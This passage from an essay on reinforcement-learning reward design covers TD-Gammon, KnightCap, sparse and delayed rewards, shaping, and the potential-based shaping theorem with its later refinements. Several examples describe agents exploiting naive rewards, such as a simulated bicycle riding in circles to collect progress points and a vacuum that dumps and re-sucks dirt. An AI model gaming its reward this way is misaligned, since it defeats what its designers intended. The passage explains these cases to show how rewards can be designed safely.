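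One of Tesauro's smaller experiments resembles the chess example. In the last stage of a backgammon game, when the two sides can no longer block each other, a simple rule is nearly always right: make the move that takes the most pieces off the board. Tesauro trained networks on this stage using only the result of each game, then tested them on 210 positions with a known best move. Networks with a hidden layer, which can represent more complicated functions, did better than networks without one. Tesauro took this as evidence that they had learned more than the simple rule. A designer who rewarded each piece taken off the board would have rewarded the program for following the rule even when it was wrong.

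The same experiment shows that a correct reward is not enough to ensure good play. The networks' predictions kept getting more accurate with training, but their choice of moves usually peaked after some tens of thousands of games and then got worse. One possible reason is that the training and test positions were different. Another is that the method minimised prediction errors, while the user cares about the moves. Tesauro gives an example with two moves whose true chances of winning are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates 0.842 and 0.843 is very accurate but picks the wrong move, while one that estimates 0.719 and 0.621 is far off but picks the right one.

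In backgammon, a player who removes all their pieces before the opponent removes any wins a "gammon", which is worth double. For races, where gammons are possible, Tesauro had the network estimate the chance of each outcome and counted a gammon as 2 points. The extra point fits the "what, not how" rule because the rules of backgammon make a gammon worth more, whereas the rules of chess give no value to taking a piece.

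Sutton and Barto's later account, in *Applications and Case Studies*, covers several versions of the program, called TD-Gammon. The reward was zero except for a win, and γ was 1. Early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves because the program played so poorly, but it improved quickly after a few dozen games. After about 300,000 games, the first version played about as well as the best earlier programs, including Tesauro's Neurogammon, which had learned from expert moves and used features designed for backgammon.

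Tesauro then added the expert features to the network's input without changing the reward. The resulting program, TD-Gammon 1.0, lost to leading human players by only 13 points over 51 games. Version 2.1 trained on 1,500,000 games and searched further ahead. It lost to the expert Bill Robertie by 1 point over 40 games. Version 3.0 beat another expert, Kazaros, by 6 points over 20 games. These matches are short for a game with dice, so the scores are only a rough guide to strength.

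TD-Gammon also played some opening positions differently from the best human players, who later adopted its moves. Rewarding the conventional openings would have encouraged the program to keep making the weaker moves. This is a strong practical argument for the "what, not how" rule, since a designer with the right goal may still be wrong about how to reach it.

Tesauro's backgammon program did not need an intermediate goal, but Tesauro notes that Arthur Samuel found it necessary to give his 1950s checkers program at least one fixed intermediate goal, an advantage in material, as well as the goal of winning. The two programs also differed in their features, scoring formulas and use of search, so the comparison does not show why only Samuel's needed the extra goal. Rare rewards can make learning very slow, and backgammon may have been an easy case because the dice lead even a bad player into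 many different positions.

### Chess programs that learned the value of pieces

*Learning To Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2001) describes KnightCap, a program that learned from games on an internet chess server. KnightCap searched several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up weighted features, such as material and castling. It received a reward only for the result of each game.

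Baxter and colleagues put their chess knowledge in KnightCap's initial value function, as Sutton and Barto's footnote recommends. They started with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 4, a rook 6 and a queen 12, and set all the other weights to zero. The pawn stayed at 1 as the unit, and learning could change everything else. Letting the pawn's value change as well made little difference.

With these weights and no learning, KnightCap was rated about 1650, a decent club level. After 308 games over three days of learning, it reached 2150, which Baxter and colleagues describe as human master level. They repeated the experiment twice with similar improvement. The ratings come from fast games on a server and have a standard deviation of about 50, but a 500-point increase is too large to be noise.

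They also tested how much the initial weights matter. When they set every weight, including all the piece values, to the value of one pawn, KnightCap's rating rose from about 1250 to about 1550 after more than 1,000 games, in the best of three attempts. Learning partly corrected the bad initial values, but much more slowly, and the experiment was too short to show whether KnightCap would have caught up. When KnightCap started from a full set of hand-made weights, its peak rating was 2632, compared with 2575 when it started from piece values alone. Baxter and colleagues warn that these two figures are very noisy.

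Another experiment showed that how well a program learns depends on the positions it encounters. KnightCap started with the same piece values and learned from 600 games against itself. It then scored only 11% in 100 games against the version that had learned from 300 games on the server. Chess has no dice, so a program that plays itself tends to repeat similar games, while opponents on the server led KnightCap into positions that it had misjudged. The opponents also grew stronger as KnightCap's rating rose, because players on the server prefer opponents of similar strength.

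Don Beal and Martin Smith tested whether a chess program could learn sensible piece values, at least as good as the textbook 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. According to Baxter and colleagues, Beal and Smith's 1997 program scored positions by material alone and learned by playing itself, with some random moves for variety. Its weights settled on such values in about 2,000 games.

*Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (Smith, 2000), a doctoral thesis supervised by Beal, reports that programs using the learned values did at least as well in matches as programs using the textbook ones. The program could therefore learn from results how much a queen is worth, which a designer might have been tempted to write into the reward. Smith also had it learn weights for how far its pawns had advanced and how close its pieces stood to the centre, so it could learn about Sutton and Barto's other subgoal in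 the same way.

Smith then applied the method to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess that has no standard set of piece values. A designer rewarding captures in shogi would first have to invent the values, and any errors in them would become part of the reward. Smith's program instead learned the values from play.

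## When rewarding only the goal teaches nothing

Rewarding only the final result stops a chess program from giving up the game to win pieces, but it can also leave an agent with nothing to learn from. Sutton and Barto set this problem as exercise 3.5 in their 1998 edition and 3.7 in the 2018 edition. A designer gives a maze robot a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, treats each run as a separate task, and uses no discounting. After training, the robot is no better at escaping, and students have to explain why.

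Without discounting, the return is 1 whether the robot escapes in 10 steps or in 10,000. A robot that moves at random will eventually escape a finite maze, as long as it can't get trapped, so it has the highest possible return before it learns anything. Every square then has a value of 1, and a robot that compares neighbouring squares has no reason to prefer one over another.

The designer wanted the robot to escape quickly but rewarded it only for escaping. A better learning method would not help, because the slow robot already earns the maximum reward.

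### Two ways to reward speed

The designer can repair this with a cost of 1 point per step or with discounting.

| Steps to escape | +1 for escaping, γ = 1 | +1 for escaping, γ = 0.9 | −1 per step, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.39 | −10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00003 | −100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵⁸ | −10,000 |

At γ = 0.9, though, the return for 100 steps is so small that random variation in learning could easily hide it, and the return for 10,000 steps rounds to 0 in standard floating-point arithmetic. At γ = 0.99, the 100-step return is 0.37. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how long the route is before choosing γ.

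Step penalties and discounting can also lead a robot to choose different routes. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, while another takes either 1 step or 30, with equal probability. The second averages 15.5 steps, so a robot penalized for each step takes the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second route has an expected return of (1 + 0.9²⁹)/2, or about 0.52, against 0.39 for the first, so the robot takes the second. A step penalty makes sense if the designer pays for electricity, while discounting makes sense if the robot has a 10% chance of breaking down at every step, since 0.9⁹ is then the chance that it lasts long enough to escape in ten steps.

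Penalizing each step creates a new problem if a run can end without reaching the goal. Suppose the maze's exit is 100 steps from the start, but an open stairwell is 5 steps away and falling down it ends the run. At −1 per step, falling scores −5 and escaping scores −100, so the agent does better by falling. If the only reward is a discounted one for escaping, falling earns 0 and escaping earns slightly more, so escaping ranks higher.

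### What a step costs in the grid world

Russell and Norvig's 2010 edition has an example of this problem in its chapter on sequences of decisions. An agent moves on a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in place of the second square in the middle row. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to either side 10% of the time each, and an agent that hits a wall stays where it is. Every other square gives the same reward at each step, −0.04 in the main version. There is no discounting, so the expected return is

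chance of the +1 exit − chance of the −1 exit + step reward × average number of steps.

The formula shows how the best policy depends on the step reward. From the third square in the bottom row, the agent can go up past the −1 exit or take the long way round to the left. The shortcut averages 4.1 steps and ends in the −1 exit 12.2% of the time. The long way averages 8.4 steps and ends there 2.6% of the time. Ending at −1 instead of +1 loses 2 points, so the shortcut's extra risk lowers its expected reward by about 0.192, but it saves 4.29 steps. The two routes have the same expected total reward when the step reward is −0.192/4.29, or about −0.0448.

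In the bottom right corner, just below the −1 exit, an agent that moves left risks slipping up into the exit. An agent that keeps pushing down against the wall avoids that risk and eventually slips left. If the agent also avoids any risk of the −1 exit everywhere else, pushing down takes an average of 20.3 steps and never ends at −1, while moving left takes an average of 10.3 and ends there 11.1% of the time. Pushing down is therefore better as long as the penalty per step is less than 0.0221.

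| Step reward | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of the −1 exit, even if this means walking into walls |
| −0.0448 to −0.0221 | Accept some risk, but take the long way round from the third bottom square |
| −0.0850 to −0.0448 | Take the shortcut from the third bottom square |
| −0.4526 to −0.0850 | Take the shortcut from the second bottom square too |
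| −1.6497 to −0.4526 | Step into the −1 exit from the square below it |
| Below −1.6497 | Step into the −1 exit from the square beside it too |

Russell and Norvig draw the best policy for four ranges of the step reward. Their limits of −0.0221 and −0.0850 match the table. They print the other two as −0.4278 and −1.6284, but solving the grid's equations gives −0.4526 and −1.6497. The differences are too small to affect their point.

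Changing the step reward from −0.04 to −0.05 would raise the chance of ending at −1 from 2.6% to 12.2% when the agent starts from the third bottom square, though a designer would probably expect the change to make the agent slightly faster. At −2 per step, the agent heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the −1 exit.

If the step reward is positive, the agent earns more the longer it stays on the grid. At 0.01 per step, it earns 10 points in 1,000 steps, ten times the value of the +1 exit. If the step reward is 0, the problem is the same as in the maze exercise, because every policy that is sure to reach the +1 exit has a return of 1, however long it takes.

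### The problem of delayed reward

Even when the reward ranks every route correctly, a learning agent has to reach the goal before it receives any reward. Suppose a robot faces 20 pairs of doors in a row. In each pair, one door leads to the next pair and the other leads back to the start, and the only reward is +1 after the last pair. A robot that chooses at random will need an average of 2,097,150 choices to get its first reward.

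Suppose the designer adds a reward for passing the tenth pair. The robot will reach it after an average of 2,046 choices. If it learns those ten doors from that one success, it needs about 12,300 more choices to get through the rest. The total is about 14,300, nearly 150 times fewer than with a reward only at the goal. This saving is the practical reason for subgoal rewards, and it grows as the sequence gets longer.

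A reward of −1 per step would also help with the search. If the robot's estimates all start at 0, the estimate for each door it tries falls below 0, so doors it hasn't tried look better. Sutton and Barto call such starting estimates optimistic. This works well when the robot can keep a separate estimate for each door, but less well in a game like chess, where most positions are new.

A learner that reaches the goal still has to work out which actions deserve the credit. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), gives the example of a learner that turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back again, and gets a penalty because the bicycle has fallen over. Some of those turns may have caused the fall, and others may have delayed it.

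The usual remedy was to keep a fading record of recent choices and use it to share out each reward or penalty. Randløv gives a typical half-life of about 35 steps. A choice made 35 steps before the fall gets half as much blame as the last choice, and one 350 steps before gets about a thousandth. This works well if mistakes have quick effects, but it does little to connect a reward with a decision made thousands of steps earlier.

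### Newell's objection to win, lose or draw

In a 1955 paper on a chess machine, Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, doubted that the result of a whole game contained enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available. Marvin Minsky quoted the passage with approval in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), where he used the term "credit-assignment problem" for the difficulty of dividing credit for a success among many decisions.

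A rough count supports Newell. A result with three possible values carries at most 1.6 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Recording a player's 40 moves, each chosen from about 30 legal moves, takes about 196 bits. It would take the results of more than 120 games to carry that much information.

Newell's solution was to break the problem into goals and subgoals, so that each game would give the machine many successes and failures to learn from. The machine would strengthen a subgoal that achieved the larger goal it was meant to serve and weaken one that did not, rather than give each subgoal a fixed reward. A capture would earn credit only if it helped a larger plan succeed.

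Tesauro's backgammon program later learned from results alone, so Newell's doubt seems too strong as a general claim. But Newell was writing about the time available, and Randløv points out that the program trained on more games than a person could play in a lifetime. A robot that has to drive across a real floor can't practise that much.

### A fuller result in Go

Newell wanted more information from each game, and a designer can sometimes get it without rewarding subgoals. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1993), Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski first tried a method close to Tesauro's. Go players place stones to surround more territory than their opponent, normally on a board of 19 by 19 points. The researchers used the 9-by-9 board on which beginners learn. They trained an ordinary neural network by having it play itself and predict the final margin.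 The network took 659,000 games to become slightly better than Wally, a weak public program.

Schraudolph and colleagues then used the fact that stones in Go usually stay where players put them, so the final board shows who won each part of it. They trained a new network to predict the fate of each of the 81 points instead of a single total. They also built in some of the symmetries of Go. For example, swapping the colours of all the stones and the player to move gives an equivalent position. This network surpassed Wally after 3,000 games against itself, while the first had needed about 220 times as many.

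The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the fuller result, because the network's design changed at the same time. A network that trained against Wally also improved faster than one that played itself, but after about 2,000 games it began to adapt too closely to Wally and got worse against The Many Faces of Go, a commercial program. After 1,000 more games against the commercial program, the network could reliably beat it at a low playing level.

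In Go, the points each player holds at the end add up to decide the winner, so the fate of each point gave the network the same result in more detail. A point's fate is not a subgoal in Sutton and Barto's sense, because the network got no credit for holding a point in the middle of the game and losing it later.

The total still differs slightly from winning. Suppose one move gives a 90% chance of winning by 1 point and a 10% chance of losing by 1, for an average margin of 0.8. Another gives a 55% chance of winning by 20 and a 45% chance of losing by 20, for an average of 2. A program that maximises the average margin chooses the second move and wins much less often.

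Even a goal-only reward requires a way to determine the result. Schraudolph and colleagues also wanted to train on games between people, but human players usually stop once they agree on who has won, often before a program can score the board. The researchers planned to leave out games that ended in early resignation and have Wally play the others to the end.

### Rewards for robots that make progress

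Maja Matarić's *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994) describes an experiment with real robots, which get far less practice than a game program. Four mobile robots had to find small pucks and bring them to a home area. They already had basic behaviours, such as wandering safely and heading home, and had to learn when to use each one. Each robot chose between four behaviours based on four yes-or-no facts, such as whether it was carrying a puck and whether another robot was close, which makes 16 situations and 64 pairs of situation and behaviour.

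She compared three reward schemes. The first rewarded only the delivery of a puck to the home area. The second rewarded several events, including picking up a puck, and penalized dropping one in the wrong place. The third added what she called progress estimators, which rewarded a robot for getting closer to home while carrying a puck and for moving away from another robot nearby. The delivery-only scheme did worst and the scheme with progress estimators did best.

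Mataric argued that progress rewards save time and also reduce the effect of luck on learning. A robot with noisy sensors, working among other moving robots, may deliver a puck by luck after a series of poor choices, and a reward given only for delivery then strengthens all of them. A progress estimator evaluates each behaviour while it is running. It also lets the robot abandon a behaviour that is making no progress, which it might otherwise continue indefinitely.

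The experiment is good evidence that subgoal rewards can speed up learning, but the conditions favoured them. The robots picked up and dropped pucks by rules that learning could not change, so they had little chance of earning extra rewards by handling the same puck repeatedly. Matarić also knew which behaviour was right in each situation and could check whether her rewards led to it.

In *Robot Shaping* (1998), Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used a trainer to give robots their rewards. The trainer was usually a computer program that rewarded or penalised each move, for example according to whether it brought the robot closer to a light. They taught simple behaviours first, such as approaching a light or avoiding an obstacle, and then taught the robot to choose between them. In their view, the designer knows useful things about the task, and training lets the designer pass this knowledge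 on without programming every movement. An immediate reward also avoids the long search for a first success.

They distinguished between rewarding a robot's intention and rewarding its result. A trainer that rewards intention approves a command that should move the robot towards the light, while one that rewards results waits to see whether the robot got closer. If one motor is weak, that command may turn the robot away from the light, and only a trainer that rewards results will correct it. This is close to Sutton and Barto's distinction between what an agent should achieve and how it should achieve it, but applied to each move instead of the whole task.

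### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had a program learn to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At each step the program chose one of nine actions, each pairing one of three ways of turning the handlebars with one of three ways of shifting the rider's weight. Randløv and Alstrøm counted balancing as learned when the bicycle stayed up for 1,000 seconds.

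The program learned to balance with only a penalty for falling. In an early stretch of 151 attempts in one run, its longest ride was 7 metres. Randløv reports that 40 learners fell an average of about 500 times before they could balance. She admits that such sparse feedback slows learning, but sees an advantage in it, since the trainer only has to say which situations are good or bad and needn't know the right way to steer.

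A beginner learning to ride falls within seconds, so the penalty for falling comes often and soon after the mistake that caused it. But the beginner almost never reaches a goal 1,000 metres away by accident, so a reward for arriving gives it almost nothing to learn from.

Randløv and Alstrøm took their solution from behavioural psychology, where shaping means rewarding successive approximations to the behaviour a trainer wants. To teach a pigeon to peck a spot on a wall, a trainer might first give it food for turning towards the spot, then only for approaching it, and finally only for pecking it. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding the bicycle towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, near the starting point. Riding in large circles is also very stable, so the program was unlikely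 to fall.

Suppose a program earns 1 point for each metre it moves towards a goal about 1,000 metres away and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight there earns about 1,000 points. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns about 60 points per lap, all on the half that approaches the goal. After 17 laps, or 3.2 kilometres, the program has about 1,020 points and can keep collecting more.

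If the program also lost a point for each metre it rode away from the goal, the points from every full circle would add up to zero. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this cancellation into a general rule a year later.

The pigeon's trainer avoids the problem in another way, by no longer giving food for turning once the pigeon has learned to turn. The bicycle program received the same reward for progress however long it rode, so it never had to go beyond the first approximation of the desired behavior.

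## A formula that makes subgoal rewards safe

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, co-author of *Artificial Intelligence*, published a formula for extra rewards that closes the bicycle program's loophole in any task. Their paper, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proves that adding rewards of this form does not change the best policy.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions leading to a goal. An agent loses 1 point for each step, and the step from the last position to the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the agent can go forward and back forever, gaining 1 point each time.

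The designer can fix this by giving the four positions scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding the change in score to the agent's reward. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

### The proof, line by line

The score of a situation is its **potential**, written Φ (the Greek letter phi). Φ can be any function that gives each situation a number, and a higher number should mean that the agent is closer to success. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

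F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1 this is simply the change in potential. Suppose a run has three steps and passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The later extra rewards shrink by γ and γ², like any other rewards, so the extra return is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

Multiplying out the brackets gives

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

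Here γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only the two ends remain:

γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum because the middle terms cancel. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the extra return for a run of any length N as γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it has not yet acted when the run starts. If the other term is 0, every policy's return changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of the policies and the differences between their returns stay the same.

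For example, suppose the robot that starts three steps from a door gets 1 for leaving, γ is 0.9, and Φ is minus the number of steps to the door. On the direct route, its three extra rewards are 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which after discounting come to 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3, so its return rises from 0.81 to 3.81. If it takes ten steps instead, the extra return is again 3, and its return rises from 0.39 to 3.39. The detour lowers the return by 0.42 with or without the extra rewards.

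A loop can still earn extra reward for a while. If the robot steps towards the door and back, it collects 1.2 and then −0.7, or 0.57 after discounting. Bahrpeyma (2026), in the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects the common claim that loops earn no extra reward under the formula. The proof shows only that looping can't raise the total. A robot that paces back and forth forever collects 0.57/(1 − 0.81) = 3, the same extra return as every other robot, and never gets the reward of 1 for leaving.

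### When the last term is zero

The γ in the formula must be the agent's own discount rate, and Φ must depend only on the state. The proof also depends on γᴺΦ(s_N) vanishing. In a task that never ends, it vanishes if γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed limits, because γᴺ shrinks towards 0. With γ = 1, Klassen's slides require a final state that every policy eventually reaches and that yields no further reward.

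When runs end, the designer must set Φ to 0 in the final situation. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One earns a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. From a situation with a potential of 0, the total reward is 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second. At γ = 0.9 these are 900 and 109, so the agent picks the worse ending, as it does for any γ above 10/99. If both final potentials are 0, the total rewards are 0 and 100, so the agent picks the better ending.

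Grześ applies the same rule to runs that a designer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. The agent's final state gets a potential of 0 for that run, even if the same state has a different potential in the middle of another run.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any other kind of extra reward for moving between situations changes the best policy in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions or what it rewards can't be sure that the extra reward will leave the best policy unchanged. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is an exception, because it never changes the best policy.

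A designer who knows the environment has more freedom in choosing rewards. In Russell and Norvig's Exercise 2.5, the machine has no dump action, so a point for every piece of dirt sucked up is safe. If Φ is minus the number of dirty squares, the reward for every move the machine can make equals the change in Φ.

Later researchers found other safe forms by adding assumptions. Bahrpeyma describes a 2024 method, Generalized Reward Matching, in which the agent may receive almost any bonus as long as later steps in the same run deduct all of it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a 2015 paper offered a way to convert any extra reward into a safe one, but that a 2022 paper showed the conversion could change the best policy.

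### Material in chess

For Sutton and Barto's chess program, let Φ be c times the program's material minus its opponent's, with γ = 1. At c = 0.1, taking a queen adds 0.9 to the reward and losing a rook subtracts 0.5. Both sides start with 39 points, so Φ starts at 0, and it must be set to 0 when the game ends. The extra rewards over a whole game therefore add up to 0.

Just before it is checkmated, the program that took 34 points and lost 4 of its own is 30 points ahead. By then it has collected 3.0 in extra rewards, and the last step subtracts all of that.

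| Game | Extra reward before the last step | Extra reward on the last step | Result | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 34, loses 4, is checkmated | 3.0 | −3.0 | −1 | −1 |
| Takes 4, loses 4, wins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The deduction on the last step is essential. Without it, penalizing the program for its own losses would leave the loser with 2.0 and the winner with 1.0.

The formula also fixes the smaller error at c = 0.02, where the program gave up 8 percentage points of its chance of winning for a queen worth 0.18. Taking the queen would still earn the program 0.18 at once, but it would lose the same amount later, however the game ended. Only the lower chance of winning then counts, so the program doesn't take the queen.

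Some individual rewards look strange. A program that gives checkmate when it is 30 points ahead gets 1 − 3.0 = −2 for the winning move, but its total reward for the game is still 1.

### Dirt on the floor

For the vacuum cleaner, let Φ be minus the number of dirty squares. Sucking up dirt raises Φ by 1 and dumping it lowers Φ by 1, so the two rewards cancel. Suppose the designer adds the change in Φ at each step to the better measure from Russell and Norvig's 2010 edition, which gives one point per clean square per step. The world starts with two dirty squares and runs for 1,000 steps, and Φ is set to 0 at step 1,000.

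| Machine | Points for clean squares | Extra reward, steps 1–999 | Extra reward, step 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cleaner | 1,998 | 2 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Dump-and-suck cleaner | 500 | 1 | 1 | 502 |
| Machine that does nothing | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All three machines get 2 in extra reward, though the idle one gets it all at the end. This can speed up learning by rewarding a machine as soon as it cleans a square, but it can't change which machine gets the most reward in total.

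The potential depends on the state of the floor, not on which action the machine chose. A faulty machine that deposits dirt when it tries to suck therefore also loses a point, even if the designer did not foresee the fault.

### The same thing as a starting estimate

Sutton and Barto's 1998 footnote advised designers to put their knowledge into the initial value function rather than the reward. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) showed that extra rewards of the Φ form have the same effect on learning as adding Φ to the initial Q-values.

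The proof compares two learners that each keep a Q-value for every action in every situation, an estimate of the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. One learner receives the extra rewards, and the other instead starts with Q-values that are higher by Φ in each situation. If both learn from the same experiences, every step changes their Q-values by the same amount.

Suppose a chess program takes a pawn, which raises the potential Φ from 0 to 0.1, and loses a pawn on its next move, which brings Φ back to 0. Each learner moves its estimate halfway toward the new evidence, the discount factor γ is 1, and the game itself gives no reward yet.

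| Estimate | With extra rewards | With higher initial values |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the pawn, before | 0 | 0 |
| Taking the pawn, after | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Next move, before | 0 | 0.10 |
| Next move, after | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The first learner raises its estimate for taking the pawn because it got 0.1 for the capture. The second raises its own because the position after the capture already had a value of 0.1. Both then lower their estimate for the next move by 0.05. Their estimates for every move in that position differ by 0.1 throughout, so both learners rank the moves the same way.

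A bad Φ therefore does no lasting harm to a learner that keeps trying every move, because its effect fades like that of any other initial estimate. If the designer in the earlier chess example gives the reward of 0.3 per captured point through Φ, the last step subtracts the 2.7 for the queen, and the estimate for the losing capture goes to −1 instead of 1.7.

Wiewiora proved the equivalence for Q-learning, a standard method for updating such estimates, and extended it to related methods. Both learners must use the same learning rate and choose actions based only on the differences between Q-values. Wiewiora notes that nearly all common ways of choosing actions meet this second condition, such as picking the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise.

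The proof also assumes a table with a separate entry for each situation and action. Bahrpeyma warns against extending it to neural networks without qualification, and *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions "unrealistically strict". A program such as KnightCap, which calculated its estimates from weighted features, can't simply add an arbitrary Φ to those estimates. Wiewiora saw this as a reason to keep using extra rewards in large problems, because a designer can choose a Φ that the learner's own formula could not represent.

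### A wrong reward stays wrong

The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the original reward remains the best, whether or not that reward expresses what the designer wants. Suppose the vacuum cleaner is scored by the faulty measure from the 1995 footnote, one point for each piece of dirt collected, and the designer adds the Φ for dirty squares. Each suck now earns 2 points and each dump loses 1, so dumping dirt and sucking it up again still gains 1 point. The dump-and-suck cleaner gets 500 + 2 = 502, and the ordinary cleaner gets 2 + 2 = 4.

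The same applies to the maze robot that earned +1 for escaping, however long it took. Adding Φ changes every return by the same amount, so a slow escape still scores as well as a quick one. Müller and Kudenko (2025) similarly note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the incentive to reach the goal has to come from the original reward.

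Sometimes a designer wants extra rewards to change the best policy. *medR* (2026) studies learning medical treatments from clinical data, where the original reward depends on whether the patient survives. Keeping the best policy unchanged makes sense only if that reward already describes ideal treatment, so *medR* instead designs a new reward using potentials based on the patient's health. This may be medically sensible, but the theorem no longer guarantees the result, and the designer must again get the reward right.

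### A learner can still go wrong on the way

The theorem compares finished policies. It doesn't cover how quickly a learner finds the best one or what the learner does before then. Müller and Kudenko tested learning speed on a 25-by-25 grid, using what should be the perfect Φ, the true value of each square under the best policy. When all Q-values started at 0, the learner quickly found the best route. When they all started at −1 or all at 1, it failed to settle on that route within 100,000 steps.

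If the initial estimates are too low, the first action the learner tries looks better than the untried ones, even if it is poor. If they are too high, the learner has to try everything. Müller and Kudenko also showed that a designer can correct a mismatch by adding a constant to Φ everywhere except in final states. In a later test with a reward only at the goal, the learner found the best route within 250,000 steps only when this constant fitted the initial estimates. The constant affects the theorem only through the boundary terms.

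The rule for final states can also mislead a beginner. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained a program to cross a 9-by-9 grid with a line of lava that had one gap. The program saw only a small area around itself, and stepping into the lava ended the run with no reward. The researchers tried two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and one on the shortest path around the lava. They wrote down their main comparisons before running the experiments.

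| Wider view, 10 runs each | Average success rate during training | Early training runs ending in lava |
|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0.56 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line Φ | 0.45 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path Φ | 0.84 | 28.9% |

The shortest-path Φ helped, but the straight-line Φ didn't, and it more than doubled the early deaths. Both potentials are −1 at the start and rise towards 0 at the goal. Because Φ must also be 0 in the lava, stepping into it from halfway along the route gives an extra reward of about 0.5 at once, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal under the straight-line Φ. Over a whole run the extra rewards add up to the same total for a death as for a success, so falling into lava is never the best policy, but early in training the program hasn't learned this yet.

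Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a bonus like the one for the bicycle, which rewarded progress but did not penalize moving away. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. The formula did far better than the naive bonus, but it did not always beat having no extra reward. On a grid with a wall in place of the lava and a narrower view for the agent, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path Φ never learned the task, whereas all 10 runs without extra rewards did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not find the cause. The experiments used small grids and a single learning algorithm, so the rates may not carry over to other tasks, but one such case is enough to show that the formula's guarantee does not ensure that an agent will learn the task.

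Setting Φ to 0 at the end has another drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only the goal earns a reward, all runs that end without reaching it have the same return, however close they came. Its method therefore leaves the final potentials unchanged, giving up the guarantee to speed up learning.

### Who supplies the potential

The best Φ is the true value function, but a designer who had that would not need to train the agent. Klassen's slides show how Ng, Harada and Russell used rough estimates instead. In one grid, each move went the intended way 80% of the time, so they set Φ to minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8.

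In another grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. Their potential was

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. With t = 40, Φ starts at −36, each flag adds 8, and reaching the goal adds the last 4. This is a subgoal reward in Sutton and Barto's sense, and it is safe because the situation includes which flags the agent already has, so it can't collect the same flag again for more points.

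A one-time bonus is not automatically safe. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step, and picking up a key adds four steps to its route. A bonus of 5 for the key makes the agent fetch it even when the door is already open. Hahsler's course slides *Reward Engineering* call such milestone bonuses a simplified version of the formula, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that they can still change which behaviour the agent prefers. The rewards in that paper come from a large language model, a program trained to produce text and code, and they do not follow the formula, so its guarantee does not cover them.

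A language model can also supply Φ while the programmer supplies the formula. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that can interpret images to estimate how close a situation is to the goal. The model's mistakes can slow learning, but they can't change the best policy. The potential may even improve during training, as long as each step subtracts the potential that the old situation had when the agent was in it. Bahrpeyma warns that programs that store and reuse past steps can break this rule by recalculating only the newer half of the formula.

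*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which trains language models on long tasks such as navigating websites, argues that applying the formula exactly is rarely practical there because nobody knows the true potentials. It rewards progress towards subgoals without the formula's guarantee, on the grounds that frequent feedback matters more for learning.

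## What other textbooks and surveys of the period said

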